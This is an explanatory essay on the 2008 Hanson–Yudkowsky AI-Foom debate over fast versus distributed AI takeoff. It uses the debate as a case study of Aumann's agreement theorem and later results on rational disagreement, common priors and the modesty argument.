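# The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate as a test of the rule against agreeing to disagree

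## What was the AI-Foom debate, and why was agreement expected of it?

The AI-Foom debate was an exchange of blog posts in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued about how machine intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky thought that one project, or even one machine, might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected the gains to spread through the whole economy, much as the gains from farming and industry had.

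The debate is also interesting for a reason that has little to do with computers. Hanson and Yudkowsky both held that two rational people should not knowingly go on disagreeing about a matter of fact. They then debated in writing for a month and ended about as far apart as they had started, and later rounds did not resolve the disagreement.

### The two men and their blog

In 2008 Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large risks to humankind. According to the speaker biographies for the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, he took master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science, then spent nine years at Lockheed and NASA researching artificial intelligence, hypertext publishing and Bayesian statistics (which treats probabilities as degrees of belief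 that are revised as evidence comes in). He then took a doctorate in social science. He was best known for pioneering prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

Yudkowsky, who had no doctorate, was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He worked on decision theory for agents that can rewrite their own source code, and he was a leading advocate of the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea that a smart enough machine could design a smarter one, which could design one smarter still, and so on.

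Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of Overcoming Bias, a blog that started in November 2006 with a few dozen authors. Its theme, according to its *About* page, was "how to move our beliefs closer to reality" despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. Yudkowsky posted daily on human rationality from August 2007, and he puts the blog's traffic at around a quarter of a million page views a month on the *Overcoming Bias* page of his website. He moved to a new sister blog, Less Wrong, early in 2009. The debate took place in the last months before that move, and its readers had come to the site to learn to notice their own mistakes.

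Hanson opened the debate on 12 November 2008 with a post about an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve its own tools in secret until it can "take over the world". The main run of posts continued until 11 December. Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts and the economist James Miller contributed one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the whole exchange.

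### Foom, local takeoff and emulation

"Foom" is a made-up word that imitates the sound of something going up all at once. It means a very fast rise in an AI's abilities through improving itself. In the debate, the rise usually takes weeks, and at most a few years. Yudkowsky, in his 1 December post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, defines it as a rise over weeks or hours, after which the machine is far smarter than anything else around and can quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

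A local takeoff is a foom in which one project or machine outgrows the rest of the world. The word "local" matters because Hanson accepted that growth could become very fast. In his June 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he examined past jumps in the growth rate of the human economy. Output doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry. If another jump of similar size came, he reckoned, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. That is an extreme forecast for an economist, but it describes the whole world economy, with many firms and countries growing together. In the same article he mentioned people who imagine a single machine running through a whole series of innovations "by itself, unnoticed, within a week", and then taking over the world. He called such scenarios interesting but unlikely anytime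 soon. Yudkowsky recognised this difference, writing on 1 December that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local".

The two also had different machines in mind. Yudkowsky mostly meant hand-coded AI, a program that engineers write from their own ideas about how thinking works. Hanson thought that emulations, or "ems", would probably come first. An em is a working computer copy of a particular human brain. To make one, engineers would scan the brain finely enough to see the type and position of every part of every neuron, add models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the result on a powerful computer. If the scan and the models were good enough, the copy would respond as the original person would, and engineers could build it without understanding how the mind works. Hanson guessed that this would take two to six decades. Ems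 could also bring very rapid growth, and he called his post about them "Emulations Go Foom", but he found it hard to see the leading project getting much more than a year ahead of its rivals.

### The two opening estimates

On 18 November, Hanson summarized where he and Yudkowsky stood in *Setting the Stage*. By his account, both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. Both also thought hand-coding and emulation were feasible routes, and they differed only modestly about which would succeed first.

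Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. "I'd put it as less than 1%", Hanson wrote, "and he seems to put it as over 10%".

The second number is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view, not Yudkowsky's own estimate. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under the post, Yudkowsky neither accepts nor corrects the figure; he only disclaims credit for the idea, which he traces to Good. In a post of the same date, he said his view of the matter was strong enough only for "loose, qualitative conclusions". Two weeks later he wrote that a fast, local rise in capability was "likely", which in ordinary English suggests a good deal more than 10%. Hanson also gives no date, and he does not make clear whether he meant the chance that all this happens or the chance that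 it happens if somebody builds a hand-coded AI before ems arrive. If he meant the first, his own figure might be low partly because he expected ems to arrive first.

Still, the gap is large even on a generous reading. A probability of 1% means odds of 99 to 1 against, and 10% means 9 to 1 against. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, you multiply the odds in favour by a ratio, which is how likely the new evidence is if the claim is true divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. Going from 1% to 10% requires a ratio of 11, and since Hanson said "less than" and "over", 11 is the minimum. It seems, then, that someone either lacked a fair amount of evidence or relied on a fair amount that didn't exist.

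### The rule that both men accepted

Under the agreement norm, honest people who want the truth should not keep disagreeing about a matter of fact once they know each other's views, and if they do, at least one of them has reasoned badly or been dishonest.

The norm comes from a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976, under strict conditions about what the two people believed at the outset and what they know of each other's opinions. Suppose Hanson learns that Yudkowsky, a careful colleague who has spent years on the question, thinks a local takeoff is ten times as likely as Hanson does. Yudkowsky presumably has reasons, and the fact that they persuaded him is evidence for Hanson, even before Hanson hears them. Hanson's low estimate is likewise evidence for Yudkowsky. Each should therefore revise his estimate, then revise it again in light of the other's change, until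 they agree. The norm does not determine where they will end up, and it need not be halfway between their first estimates. Whether one machine will outgrow the world is a question about what will happen, not a matter of taste, so they could not both be right to give it 1% and 10% on the same evidence.

During the debate, Yudkowsky wrote in *Is That Your True Rejection?* that he and Hanson "share a belief that two rationalists should not agree to disagree". Specifically, they should not have common knowledge of a disagreement about facts "unless something is very wrong". (Something is common knowledge between two people when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.) Hanson's commitment was older and more formal. He and the economist Tyler Cowen had reviewed the research on agreeing to disagree in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, and they thanked Yudkowsky for his comments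 in the acknowledgments.

The expectation of agreement came up in the posts themselves, early and more than once. On 20 November, in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, Yudkowsky described himself and Hanson as both knowing "that disagreement is not allowed" and yet persistently disagreeing. He took this as a reason to look for the sources of their differing intuitions, reasoning that anything easy to put into words would have come out already. In a comment thread, he called the debate "something of a trailblazing case" and suggested that if they wanted conditions under which they could not agree to disagree, they might have to set things up differently from the usual internet argument.

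Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to conduct the debate. Yudkowsky wanted to go through the subject step by step, settling each possible point of difference before moving to the next, because he feared that starting from the disputed conclusion would set both of them rationalising. Hanson wanted the main argument stated first, so that he could concentrate on the points that mattered to it, and he proposed a pause until Yudkowsky felt ready to make that argument directly. Before then, less than halfway through the debate, Yudkowsky had commented on Hanson's attempt to summarise Yudkowsky's case. He said it was more obvious to each of them that the other was "just plain wrong" than that they trusted in the other's rationality. This was an odd thing for him to report, since both men believed in the norm against agreeing to disagree.

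### The rounds of the debate

The exchange of 2008 was only the first. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the rounds up to 2017:

- **2008:** the original posts on Overcoming Bias. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, counts the debate from June of that year, when both men posted early sketches of their views.
- **2011:** a live debate in June at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm.
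- **2012–13:** a summary and analysis by Kaj Sotala, a new post by Hanson, a long technical report by Yudkowsky, and the eBook.
- **2014:** a post by Hanson, "I Still Don't Get Foom", which he wrote after the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out.
- **2017:** a post by Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and a reply from Hanson.
- **2020s:** further essays and comments from both men as AI systems improved.

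MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, published the eBook in 2013. It has 62 chapters and more than 700 pages. The first 55 chapters contain the blog debate, with selected comments. Hanson wrote 27 of these chapters, Yudkowsky wrote 25, and the other three are the guest posts. Nearly all the posts date from the last weeks of 2008, but the editors also included one by Yudkowsky from June of that year and one by Hanson whose web address dates it to February 2010. The remaining chapters are a postscript, with two posts about being frozen after death (on which the two men agreed), a transcript of the 2011 debate, two later posts by Hanson, Sotala's summary, and Yudkowsky's technical report, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics".

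### Three readings of the failure

Hanson and Yudkowsky thought they ought to agree but failed to, perhaps because the rule against agreeing to disagree is wrong. The theorem may be mathematically sound and still make a bad rule for people, who can weigh the same arguments carefully and reach different conclusions. In that case neither man was wrong to hold out, and their mistake, if they made one, was to expect agreement.

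Alternatively, the norm may be right and Hanson and Yudkowsky may not have followed it. People break rules they sincerely endorse, and both men had public reputations attached to their views, which makes it harder to change one's mind. To establish this, one would have to show that at least one of them gave the other's opinion less weight than he had reason to, and that his grounds for trusting himself more were poor.

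The norm may also be right, but its conditions may not have been met. The theorem covers people who start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each other's current ones. Hanson and Yudkowsky may have started from different probabilities, and perhaps neither knew what the other believed. Hanson had to guess at Yudkowsky's number. On 3 December, Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's position, warned that he might have it entirely wrong, and added that he had never supposed they were starting out with "a mostly good understanding of what the Other was thinking".

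## What do the agreement theorems prove, and what do they require?

Aumann proved the theorem behind the agreement norm in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), a four-page paper in a statistics journal. He published it "with some diffidence" because he thought the mathematics trivial once one has the right framework. Nearly all the difficulty is in the framework, which also contains the conditions that determine whether the theorem applies to two people arguing on a blog.

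### Aumann's theorem

The agreement theorems use a list of every way the world might be. Each entry, called a "state", describes everything that matters to the question, including what each person has learned. One state is the true one. An event is a set of states, so "one machine outgrows the rest of the world" is the set of all states in which that happens.

A person's partition divides the states into groups according to his information. He knows which group contains the true state, but he can't tell the states in that group apart. His prior is the probability he gives each state before he learns anything. His posterior is the probability he gives an event afterwards, which is the share of that group's prior probability that lies inside the event. Two people have a common prior if they start with the same probability for every state, even if their partitions are completely different.

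A fact is common knowledge when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. To express this in the model, we can define a common set. It contains the true state, every state that at least one person cannot tell apart from it, every state that at least one person cannot tell apart from one of those, and so on until there are no more to add. The common set divides exactly into whole groups from the first person's partition, and also into whole groups from the second person's. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of this set.

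The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

The proof is short. Suppose the two people's posteriors for event A, q₁ and q₂, are common knowledge. Then A takes up a share q₁ of each of the first person's groups in the common set, so it takes up a share q₁ of the whole set. By the same argument, the second person's groups give a share of q₂. Both people have the same prior, so A has only one share of the common set, and q₁ = q₂. Similarly, if every class in a school is 40% girls, the whole school is 40% girls. If the same pupils then line up in sports teams, and every team has the same share of girls, that share must also be 40%.

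Neither person needs to hear the other's evidence for this to work, but their figures must be common knowledge. It isn't enough for each to know the other's figure. Aumann shows this with four equally likely states, which can be pictured as the faces of a four-sided die. Someone rolls the die out of sight, and it shows 1. Ann learns only whether the number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Both are asked how likely it is that the number is 1 or 4. Ann knows that it is 1 or 2, so she answers 1/2. Bob knows that it is 1, 2 or 3, so he answers 1/3.

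Each can work out the other's answer without asking. Ann knows that the number is low, so she knows that Bob has ruled out a 4 and that his answer is 1/3. Bob knows that Ann's answer is 1/2 whether the number is low or high. So they disagree, and both know it. But Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his answer, and that gap alone is enough to keep the theorem from applying, so the disagreement can stand. For all Bob knows, the die shows 3, in which case Ann would be wondering whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

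### Talking until the figures stop moving

Now suppose Ann and Bob announce their probabilities in turn. Ann says 1/2, and Bob learns nothing, since she would have said it whatever the roll. Bob says 1/3, which publicly rules out a 4, because on a 4 he would have said 1. Ann says 1/2 again, and this time Bob does learn something, because with the 4 ruled out, she would have said 0 on a 3. So he rules out the 3 and moves to 1/2.

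The economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in *We can't disagree forever* (1982) that such exchanges always end in agreement if the two people have a common prior and finite partitions. Announcements can rule out states, but there are only finitely many groups to eliminate, so this has to stop. Once a full round of announcements rules out nothing, the two figures are common knowledge, so they are equal by Aumann's theorem. In *Rational dialogues* (2023), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call this kind of exchange a Bayesian dialogue.

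Two people who are moving toward agreement may show no sign of it. For any number n, *We Can't Disagree Forever* shows how to construct a case in which they repeat the same conflicting figures for n − 1 steps and then agree at the last one. Someone who watched only the early steps would think they were stubbornly ignoring each other.

People can also agree without learning all they could from each other. Suppose Ann sees one of two fair coins, Bob sees the other, and the question is whether the coins match. Each puts the probability at 1/2 whichever side they see, so they agree at once and learn nothing, although they could settle the question by saying "heads" or "tails". Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that such cases are rare, and a small change to the example shows why. If Bob's coin comes up heads 51% of the time, Ann will say 51% after seeing heads and 49% after seeing tails.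 Bob can then work out what she saw and whether the coins match.

Two people can agree on a figure that doesn't lie between their original estimates. Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote often on Overcoming Bias, gave an example in the comments on Yudkowsky's post "The Modesty Argument". Two people each see a different coin and estimate the probability that both coins landed heads, which they did. Each person says 50%. Someone who had seen tails would have said 0%, so each now knows that the other saw heads, and both move to 100%. In Finney's second version, the first coin lands heads 60% of the time. The person who has seen it says 50%, the person who has seen the other coin says 60%, and both then move to 100%. The person who said 60% is right to raise their estimate after hearing a lower one from an equally good reasoner.

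The example was aimed at the modesty argument, the rule that people who still disagree after hearing each other's reasons should move towards each other until they agree. Yudkowsky, who was also criticising the rule, reworded his statement of it to cover only people who already have common knowledge that they disagree.

The same exercise works with the two figures from November 2008, 1% and 10%, if we treat them as the honest posteriors of two people with a common prior and independent evidence. The combined odds are the product of the two people's odds divided by the prior odds, and the resulting probability can fall outside the range of 1% to 10%. If the prior was 50%, both people found evidence against a sudden local takeoff, and the combined odds are 1 to 891, or about 0.1%. If the prior was 0.1%, both found evidence for one, and the combined probability is about 53%.

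A person often doesn't know how much evidence is behind the other's figure. Aumann gives an example in which two people know nothing about how a coin is weighted, so they treat every possible weighting as equally likely. One tosses it once, gets heads, and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other tosses it once, gets tails, and says 1/3. If each knows that the other had one toss, both move to 1/2 after hearing the other's figure. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to his own figure, and they may have to keep exchanging figures, using each new one as a clue to the number of tosses behind it.

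### Why the other person's next opinion should be unpredictable

Results of this sort describe the end of a conversation, which real conversations rarely reach, and new evidence can disrupt the convergence while people are still talking. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that at any point in a conversation between two people with a common prior, neither can publicly foresee in which direction the other's later opinion will differ from his own present one.

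The proof resembles Aumann's. Let X be Ann's current estimate of some quantity, and let Z be her current forecast of Bob's later estimate. Over the common set, X and Z both have the same average as the quantity itself, so the differences Z − X average zero. If it is common knowledge that Z is never below X, then none of these differences is negative, so they can average zero only if they are all zero.

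The word "publicly" is important. In the die example, Ann knows before Bob speaks that he will say 1/3, which is lower than her own 1/2. But suppose she tells him, "Your next figure will be lower than mine." She could know that only if the roll was low. Bob therefore learns that the number is 1 or 2 and says 1/2, so her forecast is wrong.

*The Complexity of Agreement*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gives an example that shows how far this is from ordinary arguments. Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050. Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. Most people in her place would hope to raise his estimate to 10% or 15%. Yet given what she has made public, the best forecast of his next estimate is 90%. He may answer 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but the public information gives her no reason to expect a figure above 90% rather than below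 it.

This gives a practical check on a real dispute. Each person states a figure, then predicts whether the other's next figure will be higher or lower than their own, and by how much. If the predictions are regularly right, the theorem does not describe these two people. Cowen and Hanson report that people fail this check all the time, in daily life and in laboratory experiments. In their example, John says a passing car was six years old, Mary says three, and Mary can predict quite reliably that John's next guess will be above three.

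The theorem concerns averages, so a single reply proves nothing. Even a long run of replies on one side could be consistent with it if a rare reply fell far enough on the other side to balance them. The check also can't identify who is at fault. Cowen and Hanson conclude that John is giving too little weight to Mary's estimate, but only by assuming that Mary is rational. The disputants must also state their estimates as numbers. Hanson thought his result easier to test than earlier ones, though still "far from easy".

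### The cost of talking and the cost of computing

Aaronson proved, roughly, that honest people would not need too long to reach agreement. When he began, he expected to find the opposite, which might have explained why they fail to agree.

Aaronson asked for approximate agreement, meaning that two people's estimates differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages. Coming within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75 takes at most 64 messages, and coming within 0.1 with probability 0.9 takes at most 1,000. The limit doesn't depend on how much the two people know, so it is the same for two experts as for two beginners.

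As long as two people often differ by more than ε, each message shifts an estimate by about ε, in a direction neither could have predicted. The estimates therefore follow a random walk between 0 and 1, which reaches one end after about 1/ε² steps.

An exact probability could take endlessly many digits to write down, so even a few messages could be endlessly long. Aaronson avoided this problem with a version in which each message is only two bits long. The two people imagine a third, Charlie, who hears everything they say but has no information of his own. Each in turn says only whether his estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it, or close to it. This version takes at most 3,072/(δε²) messages, and Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. For ε = δ = 0.25, the limit is 196,608 messages, or about 49 kilobytes, which is less than the text of a short book.

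When the disputed probabilities are small, an ε of 0.1 can be too loose, because it counts 1% and 10% as agreement. Bringing such estimates within one percentage point of each other, with probability 0.9, raises the limit on full-estimate messages to 100,000. The probability of success is calculated from the two people's common prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, they may find themselves in a state they thought almost impossible, where the guarantee offers little assurance. The form of the messages also matters. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026), people announce which action they think best instead of a probability, and in some cases agreement takes arbitrarily many bits even though another way of communicating would need few.

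Reaching agreement takes far more computation than communication. To interpret a message, Bob has to consider every state that Alice might be in and what she would have said in each. If a state takes 10,000 bits to describe, there are 2^10,000 possible states. Aaronson has his agents sample states instead of listing them, and add a little random noise to their messages so that small sampling errors don't change what they say. He then counts how many times they must perform two basic operations: imagining a state that fits what one of them knows, and working out the answer to the question in that state.

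For ε = δ = 0.5, a very loose standard, this noisy version needs at most 16 messages, but Aaronson calculates that it also needs more than 2 to the power of 36,864 basic operations, a number with over 11,000 digits. He agrees that the procedure isn't practical, and he expects better ones. He also points out that real people have some ability to imagine directly what would explain a remark, which his agents lack. From this he concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His case is strong for the amount of communication needed, but for computation he proved that the number of operations does not grow with the amount people know, and that number can still be hopelessly large.

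### People who make mistakes

Real people also miscalculate. In his doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (1998), Hanson tested whether such errors, combined with different information, could explain why two decent reasoners keep disagreeing. He modeled them as "Bayesian wannabes", who want to have the estimates that a perfect Bayesian would form from the same information. Their actual estimates can be off by any amount, and the error can vary from state to state.

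Wannabes can disagree about a calculation. Hanson imagines one who always takes π to be 3.14 and another who always takes it to be 22/7. Each knows the other's method, and neither is willing to calculate π more precisely. Learning more about the world would not settle their disagreement, because π is the same in every possible state. Hanson asked whether all lasting disagreements between wannabes with a common prior are ultimately of this kind.

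Under fairly weak conditions, people who knowingly disagree about one question must also disagree about the size of somebody's average error. Hanson uses the example of two jurors in the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. Suppose both are well aware that the first juror thinks Simpson's guilt likelier than the second does. If each juror's errors averaged zero across all the states in which they disagree this way, their estimates would have the same average, much as in Aumann's proof, and there would be no gap. So at least one juror must be biased, meaning that his errors don't average zero. But each juror thinks his own errors average about zero, since otherwise he would have corrected for them, an attitude Hanson calls "self-respect". A juror who is also "savvy" enough to see the connection must therefore conclude that the other is biased.

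This second disagreement is like the one about π, because an average over states is the same number whichever state is the true one. A juror's private information about the trial has no bearing on that average. The published version, *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003), concludes that disagreements are not fundamentally due to differing information. Wannabes therefore can't justify a continuing disagreement by saying that one knows things the other doesn't. They must have different priors or disagree over who reasons badly.

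The thesis leaves open whether such a difference is itself irrational. A person's average error may be a fixed number, but nobody can compute it, and two people may estimate it differently for reasons that neither knows how to correct. When a reader raised roughly this objection, Hanson replied that people can always close the gap by moving towards each other, and that refusing to is irrational if it makes them less accurate on average. The reader then asked how far they should move and which cases the average should cover, and the theorem doesn't settle either question.

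### The conditions

Later work has loosened many of Aumann's assumptions, and Cowen and Hanson collect the results. The theorems rule out a lasting disagreement between two people only if roughly the following is true of them.

- They mean the same thing by the question, and they agree on what the right answer would be in each possible state. The question can be as broad as they like.
- Each wants the truth and says what he believes, and each takes the other to be doing the same. Some doubt is allowed. If Mary gives a 5% chance to John's being insincere or having misheard her, that doubt can move her probability by at most five percentage points, because her estimate is a weighted average of the two cases. For a disputed probability of 1%, however, five points is a lot.
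- Each revises his opinion by Bayes' rule, or at least has what Cowen and Hanson call a "rational core". They compare it to a sensible chief executive with unreliable staff, who treats their reports as data and tries to correct for their biases.
- Each can work out what the other would say in any given state. Aumann thought that this cost nothing, since a full description of a state includes what everybody has learned. For human beings it is a heavy demand.
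- Their estimates are common knowledge. Knowing each other's arguments is not the same thing. On the other hand, they don't need exact figures, because common knowledge of who has the higher estimate is enough. Near-certainty will also do in place of certainty, though it yields only near-agreement.
- They have gone on exchanging estimates until the estimates stopped moving. Hanson's unpredictability result does without this condition.
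- They have a common prior. None of the relaxations above removes this one, and two people with different priors can disagree for ever without either making a mistake in calculation. Aumann took the assumption from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that people with the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. He admitted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other do in fact disagree, but he thought they might instead be attributing systematic biases to each other. Aaronson, having found that neither talking nor computing was the obstacle he had expected, decided that the common prior was the assumption to give up. Five-year-olds at Sunday school, he wrote, are not updating a shared prior over possible religions. They are getting their priors there.

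## Which rules about disagreement had each man accepted before the debate?

The agreement theorems assume a common prior, so anyone can escape them by claiming to have a different prior. Hanson spent years arguing that people are rarely entitled to this excuse. Yudkowsky accepted the theorems but doubted that people could use them to decide what to do when someone disagreed with them. The two had argued about this since 2001. By the time they debated AI, both accepted the theorems and the slogan against agreeing to disagree, but they had no shared procedure for handling a disagreement.

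In the first weeks of the blog Overcoming Bias, Finney (2006) argued in *Agreeing to Agree* that respectful, honest and rational debaters who know each other's opinions on a factual matter "can only agree to agree". This is looser than Aumann's theorem, which requires common knowledge of those opinions. Finney admitted that when he remained unpersuaded, he could keep his own view only by regarding the other person as irrational and biased, but his rule gave him no way to check whether he was the biased one.

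### Hanson's charge of dishonesty

Hanson and Cowen first circulated *Are Disagreements Honest?* in April 2001 and were still revising it in 2004. They asked whether typical disagreements are honest. They avoided asking whether they are rational, because that depends on which differences in priors are rational, and theorists have taken every position from "none" to "all". They called a disagreement dishonest when it comes mainly from people breaking standards of reasoning that they profess and apply to others, even if nobody is lying.

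They rejected lying as an explanation for disagreement, since most people in an argument feel that they believe most of what they say. They also ruled out ignorance of the theorems, because people who learn about them go on disagreeing, including with each other. The remaining explanation was that people have different priors.

Such differences could come from a general belief that one reasons better than other people. Human DNA doesn't have room for an opinion on every topic a person may one day argue about, but it could easily hold that one belief. Mood and the way a subject happened to come up also influence people's first views of it. If each person then trusts his own reasoning over everyone else's, these accidents will keep producing disagreements. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague,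 and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

John, who has a prior like this, is arguing with Mary about the age of a car. He believes that he reasons better than Mary, but he also accepts that if he had been born as Mary, he would have believed that Mary reasons better. His forecast of who is right therefore depends on which of the two he is, even after he has taken account of their eyesight, education and intelligence. This breaks a rule that Cowen and Hanson call "indexical independence".

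People complain about self-favouring in others, such as when a judge won't step aside from a case in which he has an interest, or a school administrator favours his own son for an award. They usually accept that the man believes what he says, but object that he has no good reason to believe it. Cowen and Hanson infer that most people have self-favouring priors even though their own standards forbid them, and they base their charge of dishonesty on this inconsistency.

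The argument is weakest where it infers a standard from a complaint. Someone can consistently blame a judge for trusting himself without evidence and still think that he reasons better than his own opponent, provided that he has evidence. Cowen and Hanson reply that nearly everyone thinks he has such evidence; if John were asked why he rates himself so highly, he would mention a project that went well. This is a good reason for suspicion in general, but it doesn't settle what to think when one person's evidence really is better.

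Cowen and Hanson call someone "meta-rational" if he seeks the truth honestly, forms opinions as if he understood the theory of disagreement, and has no self-favouring priors. To estimate how many such people there could be, they suppose that one in ten thousand of two million academics is meta-rational, and that each academic has a thousand long conversations with random colleagues. About ten pairs should then have recognised each other and stopped disagreeing dishonestly. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs, except perhaps some that looked like cults or fan clubs. So a reader of their paper probably isn't meta-rational, even if he would like to be.

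They argue that being cleverer or better informed than your opponent matters mostly as evidence of which of you is deceiving himself. They suggest looking for observable signs of self-deception, such as self-interest, emotional arousal, informal analysis and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments. You would then disagree only with people who show these signs more strongly than you do. But they add that a self-deceiver can choose the signs that favor him, and they close by admitting that they have "no general recipe".

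### Where a prior comes from

Someone might accept all of this and still say that his prior is simply what he started with. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, replied by asking where the prior came from. Genes, upbringing or some accident produced it, and a person can have beliefs about how that process works. Those beliefs are his pre-prior. Hanson imagines the person before he knows which prior he will get. His actual prior should then equal the opinion he would reach on learning which priors nature had given to everybody. For two people, the condition on the first is

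q₁(E | p₁, p₂) = p₁(E),

where E is the event in dispute, p₁ and p₂ are the two people's priors, and q₁ is the first person's pre-prior.

Hanson illustrates the condition with an imaginary gene for optimism. In a numerical example, a brother and sister disagree about whether the family shop will survive. A fair, independent coin toss gives each child either the mother's optimistic gene, which sets the prior at 60%, or the father's pessimistic gene, which sets it at 20%. The brother inherits the optimistic gene and the sister the pessimistic one. The brother can keep his 60% only if he thought beforehand that the shop's chances were 60% if he got the optimistic gene and 20% if he didn't. By Bayes' rule, he must then have thought that his chance of inheriting the optimistic gene was three in four if the shop was going to survive, but only one in three if it was going to fail.

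That is absurd, since the future of a shop has no effect on which gene a child inherits. Once the brother admits this, he can learn nothing about the shop from his gene, and his prior should be the same whichever gene he has. If he could just as easily have received his sister's prior, the two priors must be equal. The argument doesn't determine the shared figure, but siblings who stick to 60% and 20% must also disagree about where their priors came from, each believing that his or her own is specially connected to the truth.

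Finney (2005) had already put a simpler case to Yudkowsky in an email on overconfidence and meta-rationality. A machine makes a perfect duplicate of you, and the two of you study a question separately for a year. One comes back with a probability of 1/10 and the other with 9/10. You started with the same prior and could as easily have been the other copy, so it is hard to see why you should favour your own figure. Hanson's paper extends this symmetry from copies to people who got their priors from the same kind of process.

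The condition is demanding. In a comment in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Prerationality*, Hanson later agreed that you fail it if you think, "had a crazy person programmed me, I'd have crazy beliefs". Yet most of us similarly think that people born into a more superstitious age were wrong, and that we would have been wrong in their place. Hanson said that his main aim was to stop non-crazy people from using different priors as an excuse for disagreeing. This requires them to agree first that they are both non-crazy.

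### Yudkowsky's exception for himself

Yudkowsky replied to the first version of the Cowen–Hanson paper in a May 2001 mailing-list post, *How You Say You Tell the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He pointed out that rational people might be so rare that they hardly ever met. If two of them did meet, each would at first take the other for one of the irrational majority. He saw that almost every reader would use this argument to excuse their own disagreements, and that outsiders couldn't tell a true excuse from a false one. He then rated himself "substantially less self-deceptive than even Robin Hanson", but granted that nothing he could say would prove it.

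Hanson (2001), in his reply the same day, proposed that the two of them first study other people to work out which signs went with self-deception, then look for those signs in themselves. He thought they should rely on other people's research, because a sufficiently cunning self-deceiver might choose signs that suited him. This was the closest their early exchanges came to a procedure. Yudkowsky had also remarked that some of their recent ideas were converging, which probably meant that at least one of them was getting smarter. Hanson replied that they might just be converging on "the same path of error".

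Two days later, in the same discussion, Finney (2001) was still asking how two rational people who both knew the theory should resolve a disagreement in practice. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would entitle someone to keep their own view. In their exchange of 8 May 2001, Hanson said that to prefer your own thinking you have to assume you are more meta-rational than the other person. Yudkowsky replied that you have to assume you are better informed or a better thinker. Years of work on a subject can count directly in your favour under Yudkowsky's condition, but under Hanson's you must first ask whether you are fooling yourself about what those years were worth.

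### The modesty argument

In *The Modesty Argument*, posted on 10 December 2006, Yudkowsky accepted Aumann's theorem for ideal Bayesians but denied that people should imitate them by moving their beliefs towards each other's. Five accurate maps of a city will match, he wrote, but so will five maps that someone invents at home with the curtains drawn. Bayesians end up consistent because they aim at accuracy, and someone who aims at consistency instead may never become accurate.

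Yudkowsky conceded that when two people disagree, splitting the difference improves their average score under a standard way of grading forecasts. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, so a score nearer zero is better. Suppose one person gives 90% to a claim, another gives it 10%, and it is true. They score about −0.11 and −2.30, an average of −1.20. If both had moved to 50%, both would have scored −0.69, which is a better average but a much worse score for the person who was right. Yudkowsky replied that improving the average is a kind of altruism, whereas rationality concerns only whether the claim is true.

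Defenders of modesty can answer that you don't know which of the two you are. If the chances are even, you should take the deal. Under the same scoring rule, a person at 90% should refuse to move to 50% only if claims of that sort turn out true more than about 73% of the time. So the argument depends on how often you are right in such disputes, and whether you can know that.

Yudkowsky thought that you can sometimes obviously know you are right, even when people who are wrong feel just as sure. People who are dreaming often believe they are awake, he argued, but that gives you no reason to wonder at midday whether you are asleep. A creationist may offer to compromise, with both of you putting 50% on natural selection, and may be as sure as you are that the other is the fool, but you can still know that he is wrong. In a real phone call that Yudkowsky also cited, a customer called George tried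 to explain to Verizon that 0.002 dollars per kilobyte is not the same price as 0.002 cents. Five levels of customer support, up to the floor manager, told George he was mistaken, but Yudkowsky thought this gave him no reason to doubt his arithmetic.

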